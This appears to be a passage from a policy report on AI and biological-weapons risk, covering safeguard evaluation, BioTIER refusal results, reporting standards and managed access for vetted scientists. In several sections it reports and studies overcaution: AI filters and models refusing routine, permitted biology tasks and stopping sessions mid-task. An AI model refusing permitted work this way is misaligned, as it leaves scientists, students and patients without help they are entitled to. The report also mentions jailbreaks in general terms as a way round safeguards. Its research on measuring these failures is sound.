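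| **Deter attacks** | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Well-funded groups and states |

States and other well-resourced groups might be "immune to access controls", according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, so the strategy adds detection and deterrence to restriction.

Detection depends on combining weak signals. Someone might question several AI models, approach several DNA sellers and buy materials from separate suppliers. Each company would see something ambiguous, and only a shared system could reveal the pattern. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and each of three warning signs is 20 times as common among attackers as among honest scientists. One sign raises the probability that a user is an attacker to about 1 in 50,000. All three raise it to about 1 in 125, if the signs are independent.

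This pattern would justify a closer look but not an accusation, because more than 100 honest scientists would show it for every attacker. A shared system would therefore need rules on what companies may disclose about their users, and people to investigate its alerts. RAND says that no single company, agency or nation could build the necessary infrastructure, and that several of the nine mitigations lose their effectiveness if the United States acts without other countries.

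Deterrence aims to dissuade potential attackers. Attribution, or finding out who was responsible, helps because an attacker who expects to be identified has more to lose. Quick detection of an outbreak and a strong response also reduce what an attacker can hope to achieve, which is why the strategy, according to Axios, treats public health preparedness as deterrence. This argument is most convincing for states, which have territory, leaders and populations to protect. It is less convincing for a cult that welcomes catastrophe or a person who expects to die, and deterrence does not prevent laboratory accidents.

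### Models, materials or outbreaks

Few specialists argue for only one kind of defence, and the dispute is mainly about where to put scarce money and attention. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts agreed on the value of layers across AI and biology, including model safeguards, access controls and synthesis screening. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) also has a wide range of priorities, including removing information from models, filtering the inputs and outputs of biological design tools, paying people who find safety flaws, enforcing existing protections on materials, and improving disease surveillance.

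Some sceptics doubt that AI safeguards would do much good. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and remain the deadliest such attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people with the skills to use a bioweapon do not necessarily want to. If attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, limiting what millions of users can learn may prevent very few.

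This argument is reassuring about today's experts but less so about a world with many more capable people. If one capable person in a million would attempt an attack, the pool of 30,000 people in the estimate that Peppin and colleagues cited would contain 0.03 attackers on average, and a pool of 3 million would contain three, even though motives would be just as rare. The sceptics' argument is stronger if physical barriers keep the pool small, and the laboratory trial provides some evidence that they do.

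Controls on materials apply whichever AI model someone uses, including open models with no working safeguards. But sellers can only stop orders they recognise as dangerous, and lists of known threats may not cover new designs. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that efforts to expand screening could quickly fall behind. It also says that designing novel organisms is considerably beyond the most advanced AI systems, so this weakness is more a reason to improve screening than to give up on it.

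Preparation for outbreaks covers even more threats, because vaccines, treatments and surveillance help whether an outbreak began in a market, a laboratory accident or an attack, and nobody has to judge a scientist's intentions. War on the Rocks calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence, because near-term AI risks resemble those from nature and from older weapons programmes. Speed matters a great deal because, if each infected person infects two others, responding three rounds of infection earlier means facing an eighth as many new cases. But people are already ill when this approach starts to work, and existing vaccines may not protect against an altered virus.

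An attack fails if any one of its steps is blocked, so no layer is more important in principle. The layers differ in how much they cost and how many routes to harm they cover. On coverage, materials controls and outbreak preparation have the stronger case for long-term investment, because they still work when an attacker switches models. Model safeguards have the advantage of acting at the planning stage, and companies can strengthen a filter now, whereas RAND expects some of its mitigations to take years to build. Relying on model safeguards alone would be hard to defend while capable open models are available and their refusals are easy to remove.

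### Gaps between the layers

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, sets out a broader plan along similar lines. It divides the work into prevention, detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. Prevention covers general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools, DNA synthesis and laboratories. The plan gives far more space to what happens after prevention fails than AI companies' own policies do.

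The most obvious gaps concern who must apply these safeguards. The Belfer Center considers frontier AI governance too dependent on voluntary restraint. Company policies and tests are useful, but they follow no common standard, and competition can weaken them. The United States has no comprehensive federal regime covering model weight security, reviews before release, outside audits, incident reports and the authority to halt a deployment. There is a similar gap for DNA sellers, because federal frameworks improve screening for government-funded research but do not bind every provider.

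The lack of reporting rules also limits what anyone can learn from cases like Anthropic's. Anthropic chose to publish its cases and says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously shared evidence of its platform's potential misuse for biological weapons. Other AI companies may have similar cases in their records, including the one whose model received the requests that Claude refused.

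## How to judge whether safeguards are good enough

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all rely on safeguards to keep their most capable models from helping with biological weapons, but outsiders have no agreed way to tell whether those safeguards work. Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti proposed a way to do this in June 2026, in GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. They note that there is also no agreement on how to compare safeguards between models, or on how much stronger safeguards should become as models improve.

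When a company says a model "has safeguards", that may not be true of every version it sells. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same weights but refuse different requests. A company may also offer one model through its own app, an API and another firm's cloud service, each with different filters. Adding tools also changes the system, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that evaluators also check whether people can interrupt an AI agent or recover after it makes a mistake.

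Developers and researchers also set different pass marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 5% of restricted questions on an internal benchmark. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends a refusal rate of at least 80% on two other benchmarks. The first standard could be easier to meet, even though it allows fewer answers, if its questions are more obviously dangerous.

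### GovAI's proposal

Sudarshan and Righetti make seven recommendations under four principles.

| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| **Comparability across companies** | 1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, with the false-positive rate on benign requests. |
| | 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do. |
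| **Accounting for the deployment environment** | 3. Report whether safeguards are adequate for each major way the model is offered, instead of once per model. |
| **Treating safeguards as dynamic** | 4. Specify how safeguards must strengthen as uplift grows within a capability tier. |
| | 5. Report how the company reassesses and updates safeguards after new findings. |
| **Preserving legitimate scientific use** | 6. Introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable. |
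| | 7. Add other oversight wherever those programmes relax a model's restrictions. |

The second recommendation covers two things that a refusal rate does not measure. The first is resistance to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards. A model may refuse every plain request and still be vulnerable to them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, sets a minimal standard based on jailbreaks that are already widely accessible, and reports that multiple frontier models do not meet it. The second is how much the model can do for an attacker, because the harm from a successful jailbreak depends on it.

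The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness of capability thresholds. A model that has just crossed OpenAI's High threshold and one that is close to Critical are in the same tier, although the second may provide far more uplift. If safeguards strengthen only at the thresholds, they could fall behind as capabilities grow within a tier.

Most current evaluations test safeguards in the model itself and do not cover access controls or monitoring after release. GovAI therefore outlines the questions evaluators would need to answer about all layers of safeguards, and sketches how the answers could be combined into "safeguard levels". A level would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given kind of attacker, such as a novice working alone or a well-funded group.

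Combining the results will be difficult because an average score could hide a serious weakness in one layer, such as poor security for the model weights. Sudarshan and Righetti call their framework preliminary and say that the seven recommendations, which companies could follow now, are not a complete way to assess safeguards. The proposal has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

### BioTIER

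SecureBio has built a benchmark that could serve as one of the shared tests GovAI wants. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 questions and requests written by 15 specialists with PhDs. Each item passed three rounds of expert review. They fall into three sets:

| Set | Items | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe Avoidance** | 249 | The narrow range of knowledge with the highest risk, such as how to obtain dangerous pathogens | Nobody, except specially vetted people testing safeguards |
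| **Biomedical dual-use research** | 149 | Legitimate research knowledge that could be misused | Verified researchers |
| **Related Biology** | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky topics | Everyone |

A model meant for the general public should refuse all 398 items in the first two sets and answer all 144 in the third. The researchers tested 52 models from ten developers, sending each item ten times, each time as a single message. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each response contained what the user asked for. A useful response counted as an answer even if it came with warnings, while vague generalities counted as a refusal.

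Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of dangerous requests, the highest rate of any model tested, and an open-weight model refused 5.6%, the lowest. The researchers retested four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run.

| Model | Dangerous requests refused, first run | Dangerous requests refused, July | Benign requests blocked, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | Not retested | 23.7% |
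| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | Not retested | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 11–14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 2–5% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | Not retested | About 2% or less |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | About 2% or less |
| GPT-oss 120B, the best open-weight model | 47.1% | Not retested | About 2% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | About 2% or less |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 would pass the stricter of the two marks quoted earlier, because they answered fewer than one dangerous request in 20. Nine models refused at least 80% in the first run, enough to pass the other mark, but one of them, Grok 4.20, fell below 80% in July.

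Apart from Anthropic's most protected models, the models rarely refused benign requests. The benign requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused were mostly about risky topics, such as virology or the history of a weapon, and seldom about ordinary biology. SecureBio deliberately included many benign questions about risky topics, so a typical biology student would probably be refused less often than these rates suggest, though a virologist might be refused more often.

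SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that a model can become safer without blocking more legitimate requests. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for dangerous requests was 28 percentage points higher in July than before, while its answers to benign requests hardly changed. But it still answered about a quarter of the dangerous requests, and every model that refused more than 90% of them also blocked a noticeable share of benign ones. This suggests that a weakly protected model can improve without blocking many more benign requests, but it doesn't show that a model can gain the last 20 percentage points the same way.

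### What a refusal rate can hide

Ranking models by refusals alone would reward a model that refused everything. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 frontier models on biological research prompts, makes this criticism and also uses a measure called Youden's J. J can be calculated from BioTIER's results as follows:

J = share of dangerous requests refused + share of benign requests answered − 1

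A perfect model has a J of 1, and a model that refuses at random has a J of 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.73 (0.964 + 0.763 − 1) and GPT-5 scores between 0.71 and 0.73. Their scores are nearly equal even though one refuses many more dangerous requests. J gives both kinds of error the same weight, which may be wrong for pandemic-level harm, where one harmful answer could matter more than many unnecessary refusals.

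An average can also hide a gap in one subject. A single theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous requests that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every item in that theme, which SecureBio does not name publicly. A model with an excellent overall score would refuse almost none of an attacker's requests on that subject, which is why GovAI wants results for each risk category.

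A model's rank also depends on which models it is compared with. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives its model a BioTIER score of 64.6%, second of the 13 models in that comparison, but at least 15 of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested scored higher. Beam also refused a slightly smaller share of the catastrophic requests (62.9%) than of the less dangerous dual-use ones (67.3%), the reverse of what the risk would justify.

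Scores can quickly become outdated. Gemini's improvement came from blocks that Google added to its service, and the researchers could not have predicted it from the model's weights. SecureBio therefore runs a public tracker and plans to update it as new models appear. A company that quotes an old BioTIER score for a current service may be describing protections it has since changed.

Even a perfect score would not prove that a model is safe. Marshall and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, longer conversations or languages other than English. They also did not check whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer to a dangerous question counts the same as a useful one. They describe the result as a measure of a model's refusal policy and an upper limit on access to information, and leave the measurement of uplift to trials with people.

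Of the 398 dangerous requests, only ten were reliably refused by all 52 models, and the least cautious model alone answered 95% of the 398. Its answers may be less accurate than a frontier model's, but someone looking for information can compare answers from several models. This is an argument for an industry-wide minimum standard. But Marshall and colleagues caution that companies that all follow the same standard could have the same blind spots.

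### A worked example of false alarms

Error rates that look small can still create a great deal of work when very few users are malicious. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people have one million conversations about biology with a model, of which ten are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

Malicious conversations flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

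Harmless conversations flagged: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

About one in a thousand flagged conversations is malicious. If the filter catches just as many malicious conversations but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, about one in a hundred flagged conversations is malicious.

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious conversations flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
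| Flags that are real | About 1 in 1,050 | About 1 in 106 |
| Review time at ten minutes per flag | About 1,670 hours | About 170 hours |

With the less accurate filter, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 42 weeks to review the flags. The more accurate one would cut this to about four weeks. Reviewers need enough biology to recognise a dangerous project, and someone who has seen hundreds of false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one. For half of all flags to be real, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless conversation in 100,000.

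If the company automatically blocked every flagged conversation, the less accurate filter would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate conversations to stop nine or ten malicious ones. Scientists would be interrupted disproportionately often. Suppose virologists have 20,000 of the million conversations but receive half of the false alarms. The filter would then block a quarter of their conversations, even though its overall false-positive rate is 1%. A filter with a 0.1% rate would block one in 40.

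If a company cuts false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for a flag, it may catch only seven of the ten malicious conversations instead of nine or ten. Adding a second, slower check on flagged conversations can be better. If that check cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the malicious conversations, about 1,000 false alarms and nine malicious conversations would remain. The second check costs more per conversation but examines only 1% of all conversations.

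BioTIER is too small to show which of these filters a company has. If a model answers all 144 benign items, its true false-positive rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. Testers would need about 3,000 different benign questions, with none blocked, to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Companies could estimate this rate from their own traffic if they had people check a sample of flagged conversations. *RefusalBench* notes that developers already compete over who blocks less, but that no shared evidence supports their claims for scientific work.

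### STREAM and the gaps in company reports

Companies publish most of their test results in model reports, also called system cards, which accompany a new release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what these reports should include about benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. STREAM focuses more on what a model can do than on what its safeguards prevent, but readers need to know a model's capabilities to judge how strong its safeguards should be.

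Under STREAM, a model report should cover six subjects:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test relates to, what result would cause concern, and an example question
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, and who or what marks the answers
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get its best performance
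- **Performance:** typical and best scores, with the uncertainty and the number of runs
- **Baseline:** how human experts do, or another comparison if there is no human one
- **Interpretation:** what the company concludes, what evidence would have changed its mind, and whether anyone disagreed.

STREAM rates the clarity of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a company could get full marks for an honest account of a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues compare STREAM to the reporting rules medicine adopted for clinical trials. They also point to industries where companies misled the public about safety, citing Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars.

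Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met at best, and seven were met by none. No report gave example questions, fully described its elicitation, or specified concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

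Reporting on individual tests was worse than these totals suggest, because the totals use the best reporting found anywhere. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI used an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model had to choose a single correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better. When SecureBio gave both models the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

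Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favours the model. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's results on 33 private questions about bioweapons without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or ability to plan.

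Reed and colleagues chose these companies because their reports were among the most detailed available, and some competitors had published too little to assess. The findings therefore probably make the industry look better than it was in 2025. They may also underrate current reports, which the researchers thought were becoming more detailed.

### Independent evaluators

Even with better reporting, the company is still describing its own product. SecureBio and other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, developed AEF-1, a standard for outside testers. It covers access to models, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness about methods and protection of sensitive information.

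SecureBio has published an account of how it applies AEF-1. It asks the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to learn what an attacker could do after defeating them. If the developer does not give enough access, SecureBio says so in its public report.

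SecureBio accepts payment for the costs of some assessments, but never payment that depends on the results. Developers see its report before publication and can identify confidential business information to be removed, but they cannot remove a result because it looks bad. SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test questions to itself. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the hidden ones, its developer may have trained it on the shared questions.

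These rules make outside testing more credible, but they depend on a developer's willingness to cooperate. SecureBio also reports on its own compliance. The Frontier Model Forum supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies to decide when to use them unless a law requires an audit. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, although they had no say over its questions or analysis. A publicly funded evaluator would have less reason to worry about losing a client.

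### NTI's working group

Two careful evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model because they tested it differently. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* gives the example of reasoning effort, which evaluators can set to "high" or "max". This setting can affect the model's score, but evaluators do not always report it.

NTI and Concordia AI's working group wants to establish which results can be compared and what each kind can prove. A filter test provides evidence only about the set-up tested, and an uplift study applies most directly to people who resemble its participants and have similar resources and tasks. Neither measures biological risk directly.

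The group plans a shared research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a common reporting template. It also plans an exercise in which participants decide on safeguards and release based on the same finding. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they read the evidence differently, had different attackers in mind or set different limits on acceptable risk. The exercise could be the most useful of the four, because a common template will not settle disagreements over how much risk to accept.

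The group will not test or certify any model, and its members may discuss only public information. It does not publish a membership list, and participants must not reveal who said what. These rules probably make it easier for evaluators from China and the United States to take part. They also prevent the group from examining the unpublished tests on which companies base many of their decisions.

### How much companies should disclose

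Disclosure matters more now that companies justify releasing their best models by pointing to safeguards, and no longer claim that the models are too weak to be dangerous. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares what four companies published about their safeguards. It credits OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, with a reasonable plan and decent evidence that the safeguards are robust. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information about its safeguards, and xAI said it had "filters" without explaining what they were.

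Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. An attacker could use a list of the requests that a filter misses, or an exact description of how testers defeated it. Published test questions can also end up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of 107 tests for AI agents, addresses both problems by publishing only two example tests and restricting access to the full set.

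Most of what Reed and colleagues found missing is less sensitive than this. The number of questions in a test, the scores experts got and the uncertainty of the result would not help anyone make a weapon. Developers can even publish an example question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in 2024. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* also doubts that fear of helping attackers fully explains the secrecy. Commercial advantage and lack of time are plausible reasons too.

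Government institutes have moved towards a similar division. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible by default and, at a minimum, disclosure of a test's purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, summarises the Canadian position on other information as "selective disclosure", which means withholding sensitive data and insights about jailbreaks. The institutes have not agreed exactly which information to withhold.

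McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show details that are too dangerous to publish to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which would then confirm in the model report that the work was sound. This answers most of the security objection, because attackers learn nothing from the confirmation. The public still has to trust the third party, so its independence and access matter as much as its expertise.

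There is a strong case for publishing refusal rates, false-positive rates and the general results of jailbreak tests, because customers and governments cannot easily run hundreds of expert-written tests themselves. Publishing overall scores carries some risk, since an attacker could use a public ranking to find the model that refuses least, but anyone can find that out by asking a few models the same question. The case for publishing the successful jailbreaks is weak.

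Governments may have to improvise when they doubt a company's safeguards if there is no agreed standard of evidence for judging them. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that US officials raised their doubts about Claude Fable through informal talks because no established process existed.

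## Giving vetted scientists access to restricted capabilities

A filter strict enough to block a careful attacker also blocks virologists and vaccine developers, because they ask about the same biology. The most common response is managed access, which gives restricted capabilities only to vetted users. NTI has proposed such a scheme for biological AI models, and AI companies run trusted-access programmes for their own models.

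### Complaints about over-refusal

Anthropic drew complaints in 2026 when it launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, users reported that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic had expected this, and says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

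In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's blocking rules and retrained it. Anthropic's own tests showed about 85% fewer switches from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 5 on biology questions. Patients, students and clinicians benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

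Other complaints are mostly anecdotes. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) relays Stephen Turner's report that Claude Opus 4.7 refused to share biological information much more often than the previous version, but the newsletter's author had no trouble getting it to explain a batch of new biology papers. An opinion essay, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, warns that if every new model had Fable 5's original filters, people could not ask about their health or their undergraduate coursework. None of these sources measures how often scientists are blocked, so the best figures come from benchmarks.

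For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, researchers at the companies American Wetware and LatchBio tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote 46 fictional ones with a hazard concealed in the attached data. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the AI company's filter before the model had processed the task. For instance, with GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%.

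The comparison probably makes filters look worse than they are in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming words, while the routine tasks were full of them. The comparison is still good evidence that filters react more to wording than to the underlying biology. Each error also affects scientists more when they use agents, because one refusal can end a long task. If a filter wrongly blocked 2% of steps at random, about a third of 20-step tasks would fail (1 − 0.98²⁰).

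Companies also disagree widely about what to refuse. In *RefusalBench*, which presents the same task at three levels of biological risk, strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. On this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at telling the levels apart. Its Youden's J score fell by 65%, with no improvement in detecting dual-use requests. Opus 4.7 did far better on BioTIER, so this result may depend heavily on the choice of prompts.

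It is harder to say how much these restrictions harm patients. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted that no drug discovered or designed entirely by AI had yet passed phase 3 trials, the large studies that usually precede approval. The loss so far is mainly researchers' time, but it could become much larger if the models prove as useful as their developers expect.

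### NTI's framework for biological AI models

Carter and Butchello (2026) base *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* on two principles: access should depend on how risky the model is, and security should not come at the expense of fair access. They interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and held a workshop on a draft in September 2025.

The developer first assigns the model one of four risk levels. It considers how someone could misuse the model, using scenarios that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe drew up for eight types of biological tool. Three things can raise the level: new experimental data in the model's training or validation, an ability to produce designs unlike anything documented, and an ability to work across many kinds of organism. Ideally, biosecurity experts would help, but many developers don't have access to any.

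The developer then decides whether to let users download the full model or send requests to a copy on the host's computers through an application programming interface (API). A host can monitor API users and keep the model's safeguards in place, so Carter and Butchello apply looser checks to these users.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
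| **1: very low** | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| **2: low** | General model of proteins or genomes, not yet validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| **3: medium** | Redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| **4: high** | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

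Each higher level of access requires more checks. At the first level, users show that they are identifiable and legitimate by giving an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. Users who must also show a reason for access give stronger proof of identity, perhaps on a video call or with a government document, and show that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications. If access is for a specific project, the host looks at grant papers or institutional oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans. DNA sellers apply stricter checks than even these to risky orders, often including signed approval from a biosafety officer.

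Developers can host their own models, but Carter and Butchello doubt that small academic groups could keep checking users for years, especially where staff change often. They would like funders to pay for shared platforms, which could also make models easier to find, compare and use. In slides for a National Academies workshop, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), NTI had already argued for public funding and listed verifying "otherwise unknown users" as an unsolved problem. A platform run by the US government could cover its own costs but might deter scientists from other countries.

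The framework is less definite about monitoring. A host could record the number and pattern of each user's requests, run extra checks on heavy users, and screen inputs for warning signs. It would log any alert, then contact the user or withhold the result. A few of the experts suggested a link to law enforcement. Carter and Butchello admit that many of these methods are underdeveloped, and they leave the details to each host.

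A model may also need a higher level after people have downloaded it, and checks on users cannot fix this. A general genome model might start at level 2 but need level 4 a year later, after someone shows in the laboratory that its designs work. The host could immediately tighten access through an API, but could not recall downloaded copies. Licences for level 2 models would let users share them with other legitimate users, while licences for levels 3 and 4 would forbid any sharing.

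A month after publication, Yassif wrote that NTI would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate the scheme in practice. Until such a platform has run for a while, nobody can say how many honest users the checks would reject or how many dishonest ones they would let through.

### What the companies offer

OpenAI gives biologists two main ways to apply for access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models, while GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences, has its own application. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for business customers in the United States and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

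OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to GPT-Rosalind. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while the Research tier gives access to stronger models for frontier biology. Discovery users must pass a further review to move to the Research tier. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, who have access to its most capable biology models, presumably because it trusts the extra vetting to make up for the lighter monitoring. GovAI instead recommends that companies add oversight wherever they relax a model's restrictions.

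According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Life scientists get Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which also relaxes the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. The programme was invite-only in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, but researchers can now apply. Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about whom it accepts. In 2025, Anthropic said it manually vetted the users it exempted from its filters, checking their organisation's legitimacy, their compliance with its policies and their information security.

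Results for the latest version give some idea of what vetted users gain. On a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the version for vetted users, scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to the safeguards, which therefore reduce performance very little in general science. Biologists would need Mythos for work such as protein design, for which Anthropic gives a score for Mythos (85.1%) but none for Fable.

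Google DeepMind applied a form of managed access to AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a version of it on Google's servers, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. This resembles NTI's treatment of a level 2 model, although barring companies protects Google's commercial interests more obviously than it protects against an attack. Google DeepMind has offered trusted access to its Gemini models only tentatively, and only to a new British laboratory.

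| Programme | Who can apply | What they get | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: biology research** | Organisations with a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their mission | General models for approved biological work | Controls against insider misuse; reports of suspected misuse within 24 hours |
| **OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind** | Business customers worldwide; academic laboratories at US universities | Specialised models in two tiers | Review of the organisation; named users only; monitoring |
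| **OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense** | Qualified teams worldwide building defences | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind and technical support | Vetting of partners |
| **Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program** | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Vetting; for Mythos, data kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring |
| **Google DeepMind: AlphaFold 3** | Anyone for the hosted version; non-commercial users for the weights | Predictions of molecular structure | Google controls the hosted version |

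Monitoring can deter the users these programmes are for, because a drug company may not want an AI company to store its unpublished research. Anthropic plans to let business customers keep their prompts and answers on their own systems, where automated checks would run.

### Access for pandemic defence

Some programmes give priority to people working on pandemic defences. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers sponsored access for work such as early detection and screening. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, develops tools that check DNA orders for dangerous functions. OpenAI has also extended access to selected US and allied government partners and to the vaccine funder CEPI. Early access gives defenders a head start if attackers would otherwise get the same tools at the same time.

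CEPI is designing an AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, to speed up vaccine development, with the target of a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat. AI agents would connect data and tools for every stage from pathogen surveillance to the application for regulatory approval. Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* describes managed access as the foundation of the platform's security. Users who need riskier data or tools would face stricter checks, and those who need the full range would sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners.

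To back up the checks, CEPI plans a federated data system, which keeps data in separate places instead of one central store, so a single break-in should expose less. CEPI would also assess each model's risks before adding it to the platform, and a separate AI agent might monitor the whole system for signs of misuse. RAND is helping CEPI work out how someone could misuse the platform.

Technical development has only just begun, and Carter and Olsen expect many details to change. The similarity to NTI's framework is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because Sarah Carter co-wrote both. An outbreak would be the hardest test of the design, because many new users would need access within days, just when the staff who check them would be busiest. CEPI could reduce this problem by vetting laboratories in advance.

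The British government announced the largest of these projects, the AI Biosecurity Lab, in October 2026. It will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. According to the government's text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer republished, the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. A scientific advisory committee will support it, and it will work with the national agencies for human health, animal and plant health, and defence science.

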